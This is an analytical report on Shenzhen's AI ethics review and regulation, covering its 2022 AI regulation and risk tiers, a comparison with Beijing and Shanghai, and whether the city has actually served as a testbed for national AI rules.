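### Deadlines and the city's AI ethics committee

The Shenzhen plan gave departments, districts and institutions until June 2025 to set up their ethics systems and committees. It also called for a city ethics platform by the end of 2025 to offer reviews, risk warnings, training and advice. The plan suggests building the platform around the existing Shenzhen Biomedical Ethics Review Committee and extending the work to AI.

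Departments in the coordination mechanism must report on the previous year's work every January, so the Shenzhen bureau should have received reports on the 2025 tasks in January 2026. The plan does not require the bureau to publish these reports or departments to publish individual reviews or penalties, although departments are supposed to use typical cases as warnings. Outsiders therefore have no guaranteed way to learn whether the city met its deadlines or how often it has punished anyone.

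It is also unclear whether the city's AI ethics committee exists. In the 2022 regulation, the Standing Committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress told the city government to set one up and assigned its daily work to the industry bureau. The committee would study ethical and safety rules for AI, publish guidelines and examples of good practice, and assess whether companies followed the rules. The 2024 plan does not mention the committee, which would be odd if it was active by then, but the plan covers every science and may simply have left it out.

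The regulation also encourages people to report violations in AI research and applications to the industry bureau, while the plan makes the Shenzhen bureau responsible for investigating city research projects. The regulation gives the Shenzhen bureau one AI governance task of its own, running "social experiments" on how AI affects people's behaviour, incomes and jobs.

### Beijing and Shanghai

Beijing's science commission published draft ethics rules, *关于加强科技伦理治理的实施办法（征求意见稿）* (2024), in the same month as Shenzhen's plan. Shanghai's closest comparison is its AI regulation, published in English by AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *Regulations for the Promotion of the Development of the AI Industry* (2022). The regulation predates the national measures and covers the whole AI industry, so it has much less detail on research ethics.

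| | Shenzhen | Beijing (draft) | Shanghai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead department for AI | Shenzhen bureau for research, industry bureau for industry | Science commission and economy bureau together | Economy commission for industry; science commission promotes "AI technology governance" |
| Expert body | Advisory committee for all sciences; separate AI ethics committee under the 2022 regulation | Advisory group for all sciences, which also supports re-reviews | AI ethics expert committee |
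| First review | Institution's committee | Institution's committee | Institution's committee, under national rules |
| Expert re-review | Guangdong or a national ministry | City or a national ministry | City or a national ministry, under national rules |
| Help for institutions without a committee | City ethics platform, due in 2025 | Regional committees, including one for AI | Service centres, which national rules allow |
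| Sanctions | National list, plus the veto on grants, awards and honours | National list | National rules; city may treat minor violations leniently |

Much of the table comes from a national template. National policy sets out review by the institution's own committee, the re-review list and the main sanctions, and Beijing's draft repeats Shenzhen's list of project stages almost word for word. The cities' administrative rank makes a larger difference. Beijing planned its own pool of experts for re-reviews, whereas Shenzhen depends on the province. Beijing also has many universities and institutes that belong to national bodies and take their re-reviews to a ministry.

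Beijing and Shenzhen also divide AI work differently. Beijing's draft makes two departments jointly responsible for the whole field, so a company would not change supervisor when its research became a product, though it might have trouble finding out which department was in charge. Shenzhen's division is clearer for research and for finished products, but vague for work that falls between them.

Beijing's draft does not include Shenzhen's pledge or veto, but Shenzhen is not unusually strict by national standards. Under Hunan province's 2025 rules for publicly funded research, the department running a programme rejects any application in AI or another covered field submitted without an ethics committee's approval. Shenzhen asks for a pledge before it approves the grant, and a pledge is easier to provide than a committee's approval.

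The AI ethics committees in Shanghai and Shenzhen also have different formal powers. Shanghai's committee writes guidelines, advises departments and assesses risks in areas such as health and public safety, but it can only encourage companies to build their own ethics systems. The Shenzhen committee's duties include supervising companies' compliance with the rules. Shanghai's departments may list minor violations in the AI industry that they will handle with criticism and warning talks instead of administrative penalties.

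### Self-review and the funder's conflict of interest

The case for letting institutions review their own research is mostly practical. A committee inside a laboratory can question the team, understand the method and stop an experiment before anyone gets hurt. No city department has the staff to do this for every AI project. Self-review also makes it harder for an institution to blame someone else. *《科技伦理审查办法(试行)》的解读与实施思考* (2024), a commentary by Zhou, Sun and Zhou in a Chinese medical ethics journal, welcomes the 2023 measures because they make institutions clearly responsible and add expert re-review where the risks are greater. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026), a commentary with an English translation, similarly describes the AI measures as a system that works inside organisations while the state keeps final authority.

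The weakness of a company's committee is that it may depend on the people whose work it judges. Outside members and the two-thirds vote help, but the company still sets up the committee and pays for it. In a start-up with one product, a committee that rejects the project could force the business to close.

The Shenzhen bureau has its own conflict of interest because it sets goals for AI research, funds the work, and investigates ethics violations in it. A serious case would embarrass the officials who chose the project and could delay a goal they have announced. The bureau has good reasons to be involved, since it holds the project files and can stop payments or recover money, which an independent ethics office might struggle to do. But these are stronger arguments for letting a funder punish violations than for letting it decide alone whether one took place.

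Moving investigations to the industry bureau would not solve the problem, because its main job is to grow the AI industry. The plan does let the lead department for a field investigate major violations independently, and the province supervises the city's system. A provincial panel is less tied to the city's funding than either bureau, but it sees a project only if the institution's own committee has decided it belongs on the list.

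## What have foreign analysts said about Shenzhen as a testbed for AI rules?

Foreign analysts have written little about Shenzhen's AI rules, and none appears to have assessed the Shenzhen Science, Technology and Innovation Bureau. The most detailed outside judgement is in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the law professor Angela Huyue Zhang. She reads the city's 2022 AI regulation as a signal of support for industry with few working controls. More hopeful writers expected Shenzhen to test rules that the rest of China would later adopt, but there is still very little public evidence that this has happened.

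### The national AI pilot zone

The idea of Shenzhen as a testbed has an official basis, because the science ministry made the city a "national new generation AI innovation and development pilot zone" on 17 October 2019. *China Creates National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zones* (2020), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in Washington, lists the early zones. Beijing and Shanghai had received the same status a few months before Shenzhen. By March 2020 there were 11 zones, and the ministry planned to have about 20 by 2023.

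The ministry had set the terms in an August 2019 notice, available in English as CSET's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2020). In principle, a city needed a core AI industry worth more than 5 billion yuan (about $700 million) and related industries worth more than 20 billion. Each zone was to demonstrate AI in fields such as manufacturing and medicine, test policies, run social experiments and build infrastructure. The policy tests could cover data, intellectual property, security, tax and several other subjects.

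Every December, Shenzhen had to send the ministry a report that Guangdong's provincial science department had first reviewed. The city was also supposed to propose measures that might work elsewhere, which the ministry would offer as examples to the whole country. This is a reasonable design for learning from local trials, but the guidelines do not let a zone suspend any national rule and do not require anyone to publish the yearly reports.

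The ministry revised these terms in September 2020, and CSET's *Guidelines for National New Generation Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Development Pilot Zone* (2023) translates the new version. The ministry kept policy tests and social experiments but put more weight on solving technical problems and bringing AI products to market.

The Shenzhen bureau eventually became responsible for the social experiments. Article 67 of the 2022 regulation describes them in nearly the same words as the ministry's 2019 guidelines, so in this case the city got the idea from the ministry.

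Shenzhen still uses the pilot zone title. In a March 2025 action plan, which the Chinese news site Laoyaoba reposted, the city's industry bureau promises to keep building the zone. The plan separately lists the similarly named zone for AI "innovation and application", which is the kind that matters for the 2026 pilot scheme on ethics review.

### From the 2021 draft to the 2022 regulation

In October 2020 the general offices of the Party's Central Committee and the State Council told Shenzhen to take the lead in exploring several new fields, including AI and self-driving vehicles. The city's legislature received a draft AI regulation on 28 June 2021, according to China Briefing's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. China Justice Observer's *Shenzhen to Issue China's First Local Regulations on Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that the legislature published the draft on 14 July and gave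 the public until 30 July to comment. The Standing Committee of the Shenzhen Municipal People's Congress adopted the final text on 30 August 2022.

The legislature itself said the draft rules would serve as a pilot for AI legislation "on a national level", in a statement quoted in Deng's *Shenzhen, China's Silicon Valley, plans to turbocharge local AI development*.

Legislators removed some of the bolder proposals from the draft. Deng reports that under the draft, government departments and state-owned companies were to take the lead in using AI and give it priority in procurement. The final text keeps the first duty but omits the procurement priority. The draft also encouraged hospitals to simplify their reviews so that they could approve tests of AI products faster. Legislators deleted this provision, and the final text simply encourages hospitals to use AI, according to the South China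 Morning Post's *Shenzhen aims to be China’s artificial intelligence hub*.

That slightly understates what remained in the regulation. Article 46 also encourages hospitals to recognise each other's ethics reviews for clinical trials of registered medical devices, and it allows the use of inspection reports from accredited outside laboratories. A company might therefore avoid some duplicate paperwork. The deletion still weakened the regulation as an experiment, because the draft's biggest changes to how products reach their first users were in medicine.

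### Article 44 and the risk tiers

Article 44 is the part of the regulation that most resembles a testbed. It allows trials of low-risk AI products and services that meet an advanced international standard but have no national or local standard in China yet. It excludes areas that involve national security, the public interest or people's personal safety.

Suppose a company makes software that finds misprinted labels on parcels. If the software meets an international standard and China has no standard of its own, Article 44 would let a warehouse try it. Software that steers forklifts among the warehouse's workers would not qualify, because a mistake could injure someone.

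The article leaves a lot open. It does not name a department to receive applications, limit the length of a trial or settle who pays if something goes wrong. It also does not define "low-risk". For that, a company has to turn to Article 66, which sets up supervision by risk:

| Risk level | Before use | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| High | Assessment and risk warning | Not specified |
| Medium or low | Disclosure | Tracking |

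Article 66 requires the city government to write separate rules on which products belong at which level, and the government does not appear to have published any. This directly affects the trials under Article 44, because the legislature's official explanation describes them as built on graded supervision. Officials could still judge products case by case, but companies have no published test for predicting the decision.

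### The Qianhai measures

Qianhai, a zone in Shenzhen for business cooperation with Hong Kong, has promised more explicitly to experiment. Its management bureau, which is separate from both the Shenzhen bureau and the industry bureau, issued 16 measures on AI in January 2024. The measures, which CSET translated as *Certain Measures of the Qianhai Shenzhen-Hong Kong Modern Service Industry Cooperation Zone* (2024), run until mid-January 2027.

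Most of the measures offer money or other direct support. An AI company that moves to the zone can receive up to 3 million yuan a year towards its rent for three years. One that releases a large model for a particular industry, with more than ten commercial uses, can receive a one-time payment of 1 million yuan. No recipient can receive more than 30 million yuan a year in total.

Only one of the 16 deals mainly with supervision. Under it, the management bureau will "explore" a supervisory sandbox, in which a regulator usually watches a company try something new under adjusted rules. It will also explore letting a company suspected of a crime avoid prosecution by proving that it has fixed its compliance system. The measures do not explain how a company would enter the sandbox or which rules would change. The management bureau could hardly offer the second arrangement alone, because prosecutors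 decide whether to prosecute.

CSET introduces the document as an example of the subsidies that Chinese local governments use to attract AI companies, "often in competition with other localities". This fairly describes at least 15 of the measures, and is the closest CSET comes to judging Shenzhen's AI policy.

### What outside analysts have assessed

CSET's work on Shenzhen seems to consist of translations and the summary of the pilot zones, with no analytical paper on the city's AI rules. In a short note on the 2022 regulation, CSET says that the text promotes AI while stressing ethics, but does not evaluate the rules. AGORA's *Regulations of Shenzhen Special Economic Zone on Promoting the Artificial Intelligence Industry* (2022) is a second translation, with a machine-written summary that an editor had not yet reviewed.

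DigiChina, a Stanford University project that translates and analyses Chinese technology policy, seems to have published little or nothing on Shenzhen's AI rules. Zhang cites it on national subjects, including the powers of the national internet regulator and a draft national AI law written by a group of scholars.

The best-known foreign study of Chinese AI rules, Sheehan's *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), also leaves out Shenzhen. It examines national rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. In the version published by the policy institute CIRSD, Sheehan states that the study excludes local government regulations. It is therefore not evidence for or against the claim that Shenzhen is a testbed for AI rules.

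Zhang assesses Shenzhen's AI regulation together with Shanghai's. She starts from the idea that a law can influence people without punishing anyone, by showing them what the government wants and helping them coordinate. A law that supports the AI industry may lead companies to invest more and officials to hesitate before imposing fines. Zhang argues that much of the effect of Chinese AI laws comes from this kind of influence.

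Zhang's evidence on Shenzhen comes mainly from the text of the regulation. The regulation sets up risk tiers without classifying AI systems into them, and it calls for risk assessments and ethics reviews without giving enough detail to carry them out. She concludes that, in practice, such provisions often seem to be "superficial formalities". She suggests that they are vague because the cities did not want to hold back a growing industry and because strict local rules might later conflict with a national AI law.

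Events since 2024 support this reading, because the tier rules still do not seem to exist. But the regulation's text does not show how officials respond when a company brings them a risky product, and the rules could be missing because drafting is slow rather than because officials chose to wait. Zhang also criticizes the regulation itself, which the city's legislature wrote, and does not examine how the Shenzhen bureau handles its part.

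Other researchers are more positive about local experiments, though they write about China in general. Wang (2025), a doctoral researcher at the University of Hong Kong, recommends combining local experiments with sector-specific rules and gradual national standards. This advice on how China should make AI law does not establish that Shenzhen already works that way. In Domino Theory's 2026 article *OpenClaw and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China*, Lu Xu, an expert on Chinese law at Lancaster University, explains that the central government sets the direction and the limits, while local governments have room for policies that encourage innovation and adoption. Xu's description fits Shenzhen well, but it mainly concerns freedom to promote AI.

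The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a think tank in Washington, places the local AI policies of 2017 to 2020 in a period of heavy investment and minimal regulation. Shenzhen became a pilot zone in those years. If Carnegie is right, the zones were more likely to produce new ways to support companies than new ways to control them.

The strongest claims for Shenzhen came early, from business and technology publications. In 2021 China Briefing suggested that the city's draft might influence national AI standards. That summer, TechNode's *Shenzhen blazes trail for national data regulation* (2021) called the city a testbed for national policy since the 1980s and reported experts' view that its new data regulation had laid the groundwork for national law. Both articles are about the city and its legislature. Their case rests largely on Shenzhen's record as a special economic zone. That record is a good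 reason to expect experiments with AI rules, but it does not show that any took place.

### Trials, copies and national rules

The simplest way to check the testbed claim is to look for a product tried under Article 44, but neither the city nor the press appears to have reported one. Shenzhen Daily's *Legislation allows city to pilot AI products and services* (2022) announced the new permission two months before it took effect, too early for any results. Some trials may have gone unreported, particularly if companies did not need formal approval. The regulation requires the industry bureau to publish a yearly report on the city's AI industry plan, and that report would be a natural place to mention any trials.

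Shenzhen has many AI products in use. Xinhua's *How China's Shenzhen is transforming into an AI-powered city* (2026) calls the city an "AI testbed" and mentions smart factories, robot janitors and a court system that uses AI. A city can test products like these without changing any rules. Self-driving vehicles are also weak evidence for Article 44, because a separate law covers them. The city government's gazette for June 2026 includes an amended regulation on connected vehicles, in force since 1 July.

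It is harder to judge whether other cities copied Shenzhen. The law firm Morrison Foerster calls Shanghai and Shenzhen pioneers and names Beijing, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Guangdong among the places that followed. These places may have acted without copying Shenzhen, since each had its own reasons to support AI. Beijing, for instance, had 38 of 70 large language models when it issued a policy on generative AI in May 2023.

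The timing casts doubt on the idea that Shanghai, the most obvious candidate, copied Shenzhen's AI regulation. Shanghai's legislature passed its AI regulation on 22 September 2022, 23 days after Shenzhen's passed, which is hardly enough time to write a long regulation. Shanghai's also took effect a month before Shenzhen's. According to the news site OpenGov Asia, Shanghai was planning AI rules and a system of risk warnings at about the time Shenzhen's draft appeared.

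Shanghai's drafters could still have borrowed from Shenzhen's draft, which had been public since July 2021. The two regulations have similar risk tiers, and both define AI as simulating, extending and expanding human intelligence. But Shenzhen's legislature says it took its definition from national plans and standards, among other documents, and Shanghai could have used the same ones. The two cities most likely worked in parallel from the same national material, though Shanghai may have borrowed some details.

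National rules show even less of Shenzhen's influence. The main national measures on generative AI, from July 2023, require a security assessment for public services that can shape public opinion. Zhang traces that requirement to national rules from 2017 and 2018, and the requirement to register algorithms to rules from 2021. All of these rules predate Shenzhen's regulation. Shenzhen also uses different criteria, assigning products to tiers by their risk, use and scope of influence.

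A general national AI law might still draw on Shenzhen. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer reports that delegates to the National People's Congress proposed such a law in June 2025, and that it would classify AI by risk. Its drafters could take the principle of risk tiers from Shenzhen's regulation, but they would find no list of high-risk uses and no record of how the tiers had worked.

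### Is the regulation mainly industrial promotion?

An alternative to the testbed reading is that the 2022 regulation is chiefly a way to help the AI industry. It is titled a promotion regulation, and 50 of its 73 articles are in the chapters on research, infrastructure, new uses and support for companies, compared with ten in the chapter on governance. The legislature's explanation also puts promotion first, followed by "reasonable and necessary regulation". Legislators removed the fast-track review but kept nearly all the support for industry, which is consistent with this reading.

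Defenders of the testbed claim can answer that promotion was always part of the experiment. The science ministry asked pilot zones to test policies on funding, talent and data, so a new way of opening public data to AI companies would count as a test. Article 44 also allows a product to operate before a Chinese standard exists, which a subsidy cannot do. The governance chapter prohibits discrimination by race or gender and the use of algorithms to cheat customers, among other things, although it leaves the penalties to existing national law.

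The reply shows that a promotion law can also be an experiment, but not that Shenzhen's was one. An experiment with rules needs somebody to apply them, record the results and pass them on, and for Shenzhen's AI rules only the plan for doing this is public. National officials may have learned from the city privately, through the pilot zone reports or conversations with its legislators, and outsiders would have trouble detecting that. Until the city publishes those reports or the missing tier rules, the evidence for Zhang's reading is stronger.
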